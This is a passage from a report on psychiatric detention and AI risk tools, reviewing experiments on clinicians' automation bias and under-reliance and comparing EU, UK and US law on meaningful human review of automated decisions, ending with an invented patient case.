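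Emanuel and colleagues would like to see less variation between physicians, and software might reduce it. But doctors could also become consistently too strict by all following the same program. A risk score also estimates who will come to harm, not whom detention would help. The researchers tried to test whether the effect of detention depended on a patient's predicted risk, but the results were too imprecise to use. A borderline patient with a high score may therefore be no more likely to benefit from detention than one with a low score.

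### What wrong advice does to accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The best psychiatric experiment on it studied the choice of antidepressant, which patients normally make with their doctor. In 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients who had already tried one without success (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021).

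Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from a machine-learning model. Eight recommendations named a drug that a panel of five specialists considered the best choice, and four named one that the panel considered poor. Clinicians earned a full point for choosing a drug the panel rated best, half a point for a fair one and nothing for a poor one.

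Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy score averaged 0.357. Wrong advice lowered it to 0.299, a small but statistically significant drop. The clinicians were no less confident after wrong advice, but they rated it as slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), so some of them may have sensed a problem.

The researchers also tested whether explanations would help clinicians spot the errors. Some recommendations came with four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with this kind of explanation, at 0.262, significantly below their unaided score. They scored 0.298 when wrong advice came with no explanation, but the experiment did not establish that adding the feature list lowered the score. Hospitals still have good reason not to rely on such a list as a safeguard,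 because plausible reasons can accompany a bad recommendation as easily as a good one.

The unaided score of 0.357 was low. Clinicians often disagreed with the specialists when deciding alone, and bad advice added far less disagreement than was already there. Some of this baseline disagreement may reflect poor choices, but all five specialists came from the northeastern United States, and another panel might have favoured other drugs. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the scores, because the same clinicians faced the same vignettes each time.

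More recent language models produce fluent medical reasoning as well as a recommendation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how doctors handle mistakes in such output. The randomised trial in Pakistan included 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

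Physicians who were offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice containing errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

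The average probably understates the errors' effect, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If those cases went as well as they did for the first group, scores on the flawed cases fell by 23 to 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of help that good advice would have given, rather than harm compared with working alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the errors without preventing them.

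### Advice to act and advice to hold back

Doctors may respond differently to AI advice that calls for action, such as a detention recommendation, than to advice that suggests doing nothing, such as a low score. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. In the study, 420 American primary care physicians read a vignette about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They first judged whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for an ADHD assessment, then read about an AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision.

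The article reports percentages and odds but not the size of each group. The group sizes in the table were reconstructed from those figures and add up to the full 420. "Treat" here means prescribing the antidepressant or referring the patient for assessment.

| First assessment | AI recommendation | Physicians | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | Treat | 30 | 20 (66.7%) |
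| Not a good candidate | Do not treat | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Good candidate | Do not treat | 181 | 39 (21.5%) |
| Good candidate | Treat | 176 | 8 (4.5%) |

Two-thirds of the physicians who had not favoured treatment switched when the AI recommended it, but only about a fifth of those who had favoured treatment switched when the AI recommended against it. The first figure comes from 30 physicians, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 81%. Some physicians also switched when the AI's advice matched their own view. Six of the 33 who had doubted the need for treatment and received matching advice went on to treat anyway.

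Most physicians favoured treatment from the start, so the AI's advice led more of them to drop it (39) than to adopt it (20). A hospital that looked only at the percentages could miss this. A tool's effect on the number of people treated or detained depends on both what clinicians would have done without it and how readily they follow it.

The comparison is also confounded because the recommendation to treat came with higher certainty than the recommendation not to treat. *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, the protocol for the experiment, describes that step as a test of certainty. The experiment cannot show whether physicians followed the advice to treat because it called for action, because it came with higher certainty, or for both reasons. The experiment also varied how much physicians learned about the tool, and a longer description made no difference.

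The physicians did not reliably report whether the AI had changed their decisions. Among the 30 who had doubted the need for treatment and were advised to treat, 20 changed their decision, but only 8 (26.7%) said they would have decided differently without the AI. At least 12 of the 20 therefore did not credit the AI with the change. Ryan and colleagues suggest that some physicians may not have noticed its influence or may have wanted to hide it. Among the 181 who had favoured treatment and were advised against it, about 48 said the AI had made a difference, but only 39 had switched. Asking reviewers whether a tool influenced them can therefore underestimate or overestimate its effect.

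### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also reject advice that would have improved their decisions, which is called under-reliance. The antidepressant experiment shows both under-reliance and over-reliance. Correct recommendations raised the average score only from 0.357 to 0.384, which was not a significant gain. A clinician who accepted every recommendation, including the incorrect ones, would have scored 0.667. Across all scenarios with advice, clinicians scored 0.356, almost the same as their score without it.

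This caution was partly reasonable, because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any of them. But doctors can also fail to make use of help from a single tool. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 50 physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources.

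Clinicians may not respond to a risk flag at all. The Educated Patient's *Interruptive alerts boost suicide risk screenings by over 10x, study finds* describes a trial covering 596 patient visits in neurology clinics. Clinicians decided to screen the patient for suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%) when an alert interrupted their work, but in only 12 of 307 (4%) when the alert was passive. The rate with passive alerts was lower than the 8% recorded the year before. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without documenting it. No suicide attempts or deaths occurred during the study, so it can't show whether the missed screenings harmed anyone.

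Psychiatrists may also be wary of a tool simply because it is AI. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, recruited 83 psychiatrists and residents (doctors training in psychiatry), most of them at one large Canadian hospital. Participants read four notes about a fictional patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Half believed that the summaries and recommendations came from AI, and half believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them, but the text was identical for both groups.

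Participants rated summaries lower with the AI label than with the psychiatrist label, regardless of quality (averages of 3.07 and 3.48 on a five-point scale). They also rated correct recommendations lower with the AI label (3.13 against 3.61), but gave wrong recommendations low ratings under either label. The bias against AI therefore lowered ratings of good recommendations without making participants any better at rejecting bad ones.

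Participants may instead have been giving credit for a treating psychiatrist's knowledge of the patient, rather than marking down AI as such. The label also made less difference to ratings of a summary's accuracy, and no significant difference to ratings of whether it contained the important information. Both questions required participants to compare the summary with the full note. Maslej and colleagues think participants fell back on a general impression of AI when a question didn't make them look closely.

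Their results are also relevant to AI-drafted assessments. Participants rated wrong recommendations 1.80 on average but poor summaries 2.95, close to the middle of the scale. One of those summaries left out the patient's side effects and serious problems in her life. Perhaps participants considered a poor summary less dangerous when they had the full note in front of them. Noticing what is missing from a summary may also be harder than rejecting a drug change that contradicts the guidelines.

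These were ratings, not treatment decisions, and a low opinion of AI does not necessarily protect against its bad advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong advice as less helpful but still did worse after seeing it. Clinicians who distrust a tool in general may reject its good advice and still accept some of its mistakes.

Clinicians could lose a lot by ignoring a good tool. In the Boston-area research, a model predicted suicide attempts much better than clinicians did. MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* explains that the model used 87 items from the clinicians' own assessments. The clinicians had already collected the information but combined it less well than the model did. The study did not test whether they would have predicted better after seeing the model's output.

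Some clinicians seem to neither ignore AI advice nor simply follow it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied doctors using an AI system that recommends treatments. Those who found it most useful weighed its recommendations as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment. This is close to what the law expects of a doctor considering detention, but doctors who find a tool useful do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

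### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias but have tested few of them directly. One proposed cause is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or opinion they see and adjust too little. An emergency doctor who sees a suicide alert before meeting a confused patient might assume the problem is psychiatric and miss a serious infection. Anchoring could explain the antidepressant results, because the clinicians saw the recommendation together with the case. It is a less convincing explanation for the primary care physicians, because they formed their own view first, and most of those who had doubted the need for treatment still accepted the advice.

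None of the three main experiments tested anchoring directly by varying whether clinicians saw the advice before or after making their own judgement. Maslej and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they decide first, but note that nobody had explored how this would work in psychiatric care.

Workload is another plausible cause, since busy staff have less time to check advice. Maslej and colleagues note that busy settings could make clinicians less critical, but none of these experiments varied the workload. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case in both groups, so the trial can't show whether more time would have helped. An online vignette is probably easier than an emergency department at night, so errors may be more common on a real ward.

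Fear of blame is perhaps the pressure most relevant to detention. If a patient dies after release, everyone can see the decision to release them, but the harm of an unnecessary detention is harder to see, and few people will blame the doctor for it. This pressure exists even without AI. Hospital administrators told Emanuel and colleagues that physicians often feel pressed to detain, sometimes by exhausted families or by people who fear for their own safety. A "high risk" flag on file could add to the pressure.

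Ryan and colleagues suggest that worry about liability made physicians reluctant to refuse a recommendation to treat. They did not test this, and the difference in certainty could also explain the result. The closest thing to a test is a 2023 radiology study by Bernstein and colleagues. According to Ryan and colleagues' summary, doctors' deference to AI, even when it was wrong, depended partly on whether they knew its output would stay in the patient's file. The viewpoint article *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) argues that AI changes psychiatrists' liability even before any case reaches court. Fear of blame is a likely cause of deference in detention decisions, but there is no direct evidence for it.

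Lack of expertise may also play a part, although the evidence is mixed. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who knew it extremely well. However, clinicians more familiar with machine learning tended to be less accurate and more confident, and to rate the recommendations as more useful. Maslej and colleagues found little sign that clinical experience or familiarity with AI helped psychiatrists tell good output from bad, but very few of their participants knew much about AI.

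Clinicians can defer to people as well as to machines. Maslej and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost a third of radiologists always followed incorrect advice, whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. If clinicians defer to advice in general, removing the AI label won't solve the problem, and a confident colleague can also mislead a reviewer. Software differs mainly in scale, because one program can give the same wrong advice to every clinician in a hospital.

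A doctor who knows that a tool is usually right, but can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong, will make fewer mistakes by following it. Doing so in the antidepressant experiment would have nearly doubled the average score. Following advice becomes automation bias when the reviewer has evidence against the advice and fails to use it. For detention, the law also requires a doctor to form an opinion of the particular patient, so a good average record would not excuse skipping that step.

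### What may carry over to detention

A search of the literature found no experiment that gave clinicians AI advice to detain a patient and measured how it changed their decisions. Among the studies that come close, *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with clinicians on 22 psychiatric emergency vignettes but did not show the clinicians the models' answers. *Algorithmic Assessments in Deciding on Voluntary, Assisted or Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* found a South African assessment algorithm valid and reliable for deciding which kind of treatment the law allows. The paper called for randomised studies of whether the algorithm works better than standard assessment.

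The most closely related study is probably one by Lily Brown and colleagues, described in Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* (2020). Most clinicians said that suicide risk flags in electronic records influenced their decisions. The features a flag highlighted mattered more than its presence alone. These self-reports deserve some caution, given how badly the primary care physicians judged the AI's influence on them. Still, the study suggests that two flags with the same score could lead to different decisions if one displays a past suicide attempt and the other a missed appointment.

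Wrong AI advice would probably change some detention decisions, since it changed psychiatrists' drug choices and the diagnoses of physicians trained in AI, even though the researchers had not told either group to follow it. The effect should be greatest in borderline cases, where psychiatrists already disagree without AI. Its size is much harder to predict. The antidepressant experiment found a drop of about six points on a 100-point scale and the diagnostic trial found a drop of 14, but neither figure can be converted into a number of wrongful detentions.

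Clinicians may find advice to detain harder to resist than advice to release, but this is also uncertain. The primary care experiment and the fear of blame both suggest they would. But referring a willing patient for an assessment carries little risk, while detaining someone who objects is a serious step that many psychiatrists try to avoid. Ryan and colleagues say it is unclear whether physicians would defer more or less to AI when the stakes are higher.

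Real assessments also differ from vignettes in ways that could protect patients. A doctor who meets the patient can notice things missing from the record and ask about anything the AI flagged, whereas a vignette participant has only the written case to weigh against the AI's advice. But a doctor who has already read a "high risk" label may not believe a distressed patient who denies being dangerous, and may see the denial as a symptom. No experiment has yet shown which effect is stronger.

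Testing AI advice on detention will be harder than testing it on drug choices or diagnoses. Jacobs and colleagues could judge answers against a panel of specialists, but specialists disagree about hard detention cases. Judging decisions by later suicides or violence would not solve the problem, because detention can change those outcomes and, in Allegheny County, seems to have made them worse. Researchers could still give psychiatrists identical vignettes with a high AI score, a low score or no score and compare how often they choose detention. The hard cases Lavie and colleagues used would be a good place to start.

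## What AI and data protection law require of the reviewer

Detention law sets out what a doctor must establish about the patient, while data protection, AI and medical device law govern the doctor's use of software. Legislators wrote most of the software rules with lenders, employers or ordinary medical care in mind, and some barely apply to psychiatric detention.

### The European ban on purely automated decisions

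Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Detention and forced medication clearly have such effects. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects patients even if they don't know about it.

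The article has three exceptions: a decision necessary for a contract, one that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and one based on the person's explicit consent. A decision that uses health data also requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The contract exception doesn't apply to detention, and consent is hardly a plausible basis for detaining a person who objects. The remaining exception would require a national law authorising automated detention. Such a law would conflict with the European Court of Human Rights' requirement of a medical expert's opinion, so in practice software cannot lawfully detain anyone in the EU by itself.

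The word "solely" causes more difficulty. If any human signature took a decision outside Article 22, hospitals could avoid the ban by having someone sign without reviewing the decision. European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes another passage from the guidelines, which says the review a person can request after an automated decision should be thorough and done by someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

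### When the score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice extended the ban in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

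The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. SCHUFA would not have to give her an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how it was produced. According to Michalsons, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on a factual finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

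The ruling concerns credit and contracts, so a court would have to extend it by analogy to a psychiatric score. The analogy is weak where two doctors examine a patient and reach their own opinions, but stronger earlier on, when staff decide whom to assess or help. If a crisis team contacts only people who score above a cut-off, the score in effect determines who gets help, even though a nurse contacts them. At the 5% cut-off, a team using the Danish model in this way would not contact most of the patients who were later detained.

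A hospital in that position would need to be able to explain the score. Rijo describes a 2025 judgment, in case C-203/22, that requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers this a trade secret must put the claim to the regulator or a court rather than refuse to explain. The Danish model's overall ranking of predictors would probably not meet the requirement to explain. The hospital owes the explanation to the patient, but a reviewer needs the same information.

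Regulators have begun to impose large fines under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) reports that Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. Many of the deactivations were temporary, but the Dutch authority still treated them as unlawful decisions. A hospital should not assume that an automated action is acceptable because a clinician can reverse it later.

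### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the reviewer's role in more detail than the GDPR does, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

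Article 26 applies to the "deployer", here the hospital, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These duties concern what the reviewer is able to do, so a hospital could comply with Article 14 if its psychiatrists were free to override a score, even if they never overrode a wrong one. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since even the physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial did worse when offered flawed advice.

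### Is a detention-risk tool high-risk?

The AI Act does not mention psychiatric detention, but a tool that predicts detention can be high-risk under the Act, either as a medical device or because Annex III lists its use.

Under the device route, software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as predicting, monitoring or treating disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that needs outside assessment. A commercial tool that predicts suicide attempts or relapse so that clinicians can intervene should therefore be high-risk. A tool sold only to predict detention is a harder case because detention is not a disease, although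 its manufacturer would find it difficult to describe its clinical use without mentioning treatment.

Tools that hospitals build themselves may not count as high-risk. The Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own device without outside assessment if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Such a device then seems not to meet the second condition for high-risk status. This could matter a good deal in psychiatry, where several of the best-documented models come from hospitals and universities and were trained on local records.

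Annex III covers some uses related to psychiatric detention. It includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare, a category that probably covers software that sorts people by suicide risk in an emergency department. It also includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, and systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and apply the law. A program that summarised the evidence for a court deciding on detention could fall under the judicial category. A score that a ward psychiatrist consults before detaining an existing inpatient fits none of these categories well.

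Annex III exempts systems that only do minor or preparatory work, unless they profile people. A personal risk score is a form of profiling, so a provider cannot avoid the rules for emergency triage by calling its score "preparatory".

The route also affects which other duties apply. For Annex III systems, the Act requires deployers to tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them, and requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Neither duty applies to a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

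None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals that use such tools must rely on the GDPR, device law and local detention laws.

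### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions as long as the person affected can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

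Health data is the main exception, and a psychiatric risk tool will almost certainly use it. A significant decision based even partly on health data may be solely automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. The British rules on automating detention decisions therefore remain close to the European ones.

However, the ICO interprets the legal basis generously. In *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), it advises that no statute has to explicitly authorise automated decision-making (ADM). An existing statutory or common law power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it. A hospital could not rely on this to automate detention, because the Mental Health Act requires doctors to examine the patient. But a health service might rely on it to let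 software decide who gets an urgent appointment.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, gives the most specific account of the reviewer's job. Reviewers should assess the decision while they can still affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and it tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

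An English detention assessment easily meets the requirements on timing and authority. The training requirement is harder to meet, because specialist approval does not cover knowledge of the program. Lack of training on the program would not by itself make a detention "solely automated" if two doctors had examined the patient and formed their own views. The phrase sets a minimum for human involvement, which a poor decision can still meet.

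The draft is also weaker on information than it first appears, because a reviewer who considers the data behind the output may only be rereading the records the software used. Detention law's duty to examine the patient gives much better protection.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software may also count as evidence of whether the review is genuine. In 2019 the ICO warned that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO added that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. Frequent agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping, so records of how reviewers reached their decisions matter more than the agreement rate.

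Human review seems to fall short in practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that many employers that claimed to have human review in recruitment carried it out superficially or unevenly. The problem may be worse in recruitment than in detention, because recruiters have no legal duty to meet every applicant.

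The ICO consulted on its draft guidance on AI and automated decisions until 29 May 2026 and was still calling the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

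### A duty to ask whether the tool works

The British Act's four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so they do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. A patient detained by doctors who relied heavily on a score would have to challenge the detention in other ways, such as by appealing to the tribunal.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older rule can fill part of the gap. Under this rule, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out the rule in the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils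 in time without the teachers' cooperation, but he had not found out whether it could.

Huq argues that where AI materially influences a public decision, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. For a detention-risk tool, the hospital would need to know what event the tool predicts, which patients its developers tested it on, and how often it is wrong locally. A hospital that could not answer these questions would struggle to defend a decision that depended on the score.

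Under the current test, a court will find a breach of the duty only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq believes that the existing test is adequate, because what counts as a rational inquiry depends on the power being used and how heavily the authority relies on the tool. Under either view, detention should face a demanding standard because it takes away a person's liberty. But courts have yet to settle how *Tameside* applies to AI, and the duty would fall on public authorities, so it would affect a private software company only through its customers.

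### The FDA's test of independent review

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The closest federal rule determines whether software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version issued January 29, 2026) explains how the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, applies the exclusion.

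Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and the last is the most relevant to human review. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the software must be intended to let a healthcare professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when making a diagnosis or treatment decision. Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, patient population, required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

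That would be useful to a psychiatrist, but it only describes the tool. A doctor could know exactly how a team validated a model and still not know why it gave a particular patient a high score. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends, and doesn't require anyone to measure whether clinicians in fact rely primarily on the software.

According to the CITI Program, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its recommendations. The previous guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the move left the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". The FDA will also consider how automated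 the software is, according to the National Law Review.

Emergency psychiatry, with deadlines such as Pennsylvania's two-hour limit, looks like a clear example of time pressure. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the FDA's example of software that remains a device, a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. PRIME, the Canadian tool that predicts self-harm or violence over the same period, would probably remain a device too. The Danish model looks 180 days ahead and has a better chance of qualifying for the exclusion. Because the FDA's test depends on intended use, an emergency doctor could still consult that model's score under time pressure.

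Software that fails the test remains under FDA device regulation, which may require evidence that it is safe and effective. Failing does not ban the software or give the doctor more time. Software that passes avoids device regulation on the assumption that a clinician will check it.

The FDA regulates products, so none of this governs the decision to detain. A psychiatrist's recommendation to admit someone is plausibly a treatment decision, and software that supports it may fall within the policy. A judge at a commitment hearing is not a healthcare professional, so software made for judges could not use the exclusion, but it may not be a medical device anyway.

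### State laws on AI in mental health care

In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, one of the strictest state laws. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation AI generates. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

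The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, and therefore psychiatrists, although its definition of therapy services includes diagnosing and treating mental illness and so might seem to cover detention. In Illinois, clinical psychologists and some other professionals can also certify a person for involuntary admission, and the Act might apply to them if a court counted the examination for certification as a therapy service. The Act's main target was chatbots offering therapy, and it doesn't specify how a reviewer should check a recommendation before approving it.

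A Texas law of the same year, Senate Bill 1188, does cover physicians. They may use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records the AI creates, and they must tell patients they are using it. The law could well apply to a psychiatrist who used AI to help draft the medical evidence for a commitment hearing, but it would not apply to the court's decision. Utah, by contrast, has granted a waiver that lets software renew some prescriptions.

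California's privacy regulator has written the clearest American definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology will impose duties from January 1, 2027, according to Rijo. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition covers three of the four conditions for meaningful review, omitting only time. However, the rules apply to businesses under a consumer privacy law that exempts most medical records, so they will seldom apply in psychiatric wards.

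### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. All are based on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

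Green presents evidence that people mostly cannot oversee these tools as the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The policies therefore fail to prevent the harm they were meant to stop. They also make flawed tools easier to adopt, because a government or vendor can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who chose and built the tool.

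The antidepressant and primary care experiments mostly support his first point. They used vignettes, though, and nobody yet knows whether meeting the patient makes doctors better at resisting a wrong score.

His second point fits the law well. The FDA exclusion gives software less scrutiny because a clinician can review it, and the British Act removes a patient's safeguards once a human is meaningfully involved, so if the review fails, the patient has lost a protection and gained nothing in return. The concern about blame also has support in Parliament. MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

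One reply is that the law could demand proof that the oversight works, and Green himself proposes a version of this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. A hospital would have to test its reviewers with the tool, in realistic conditions, before citing them as a safeguard.

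Article 14 of the AI Act already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and technical standards could define this by the share of errors that reviewers catch. Danish Standards notes that the postponement was partly meant to allow time for technical standards. In Britain, the ICO could include a similar definition in its statutory code.

Psychiatrists disagree about the hard detention cases, so a test could show only whether reviewers catch plain errors, such as a summary that describes the wrong patient or a score calculated before the patient recovered. But if reviewers miss plain errors, a hospital has no good reason to trust them with subtle ones. It would be sensible to require proof that reviewers catch plain errors before a hospital uses AI to inform detention decisions, but no current rule does.

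The table shows how far each regime secures authority, knowledge, information and time for the reviewer.

| Regime | Reaches detention? | Authority | Knowledge | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Yes | Yes | Partly: "capability" to change the decision | Partly: thorough assessment | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | If the tool is high-risk | Yes | Yes | About the tool, not the patient | Not expressly; "support" might include it |
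| UK 2025 Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the draft | Partly: the data behind the output | Review must come before the decision takes effect, but no minimum length |
| FDA decision-support policy | The software only | No | Partly: a description of the tool | Partly: the basis of the recommendation | No, but urgent uses generally lose the exclusion |
| Illinois 2025 Act | Barely; excludes physicians | Yes, for those it covers | A professional licence only | No | No |
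| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | The physician's evidence, not the court's decision | Partly: the physician must review AI-created records | A professional licence only | No | No |
| California's automated decision rules (from January 2027) | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

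## Designing the review of a single case

A hospital shapes a review by deciding what the reviewer sees and when. A workable order starts with a check of the tool and the records it used. The reviewer then examines the patient and records a first judgement on each legal criterion before opening the AI output. The reviewer reconciles these judgements with the output in writing, then tries out less restrictive options. If a disagreement remains, a clinician who has not seen the output also examines the patient.

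Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly in other branches of medicine and one at a time, so the order as a whole is a proposal. Other steps are based on law or argument.

Paul, an invented patient, is 38 and has schizophrenia. In December 2026 his sister brings him to an English emergency department. He stopped taking his tablets three weeks ago, has hardly slept for four nights and believes that his neighbours are poisoning the water. The hospital's program flags him as at high risk of violence, and a psychiatrist has to decide whether to recommend detention for treatment under section 3. The flag depends mostly on a police entry describing Paul as "armed and aggressive". The incident happened in 2017, but a records transfer in October stamped the entry with that day's date, so the program treats it as two months old.

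### Checking the tool and its inputs

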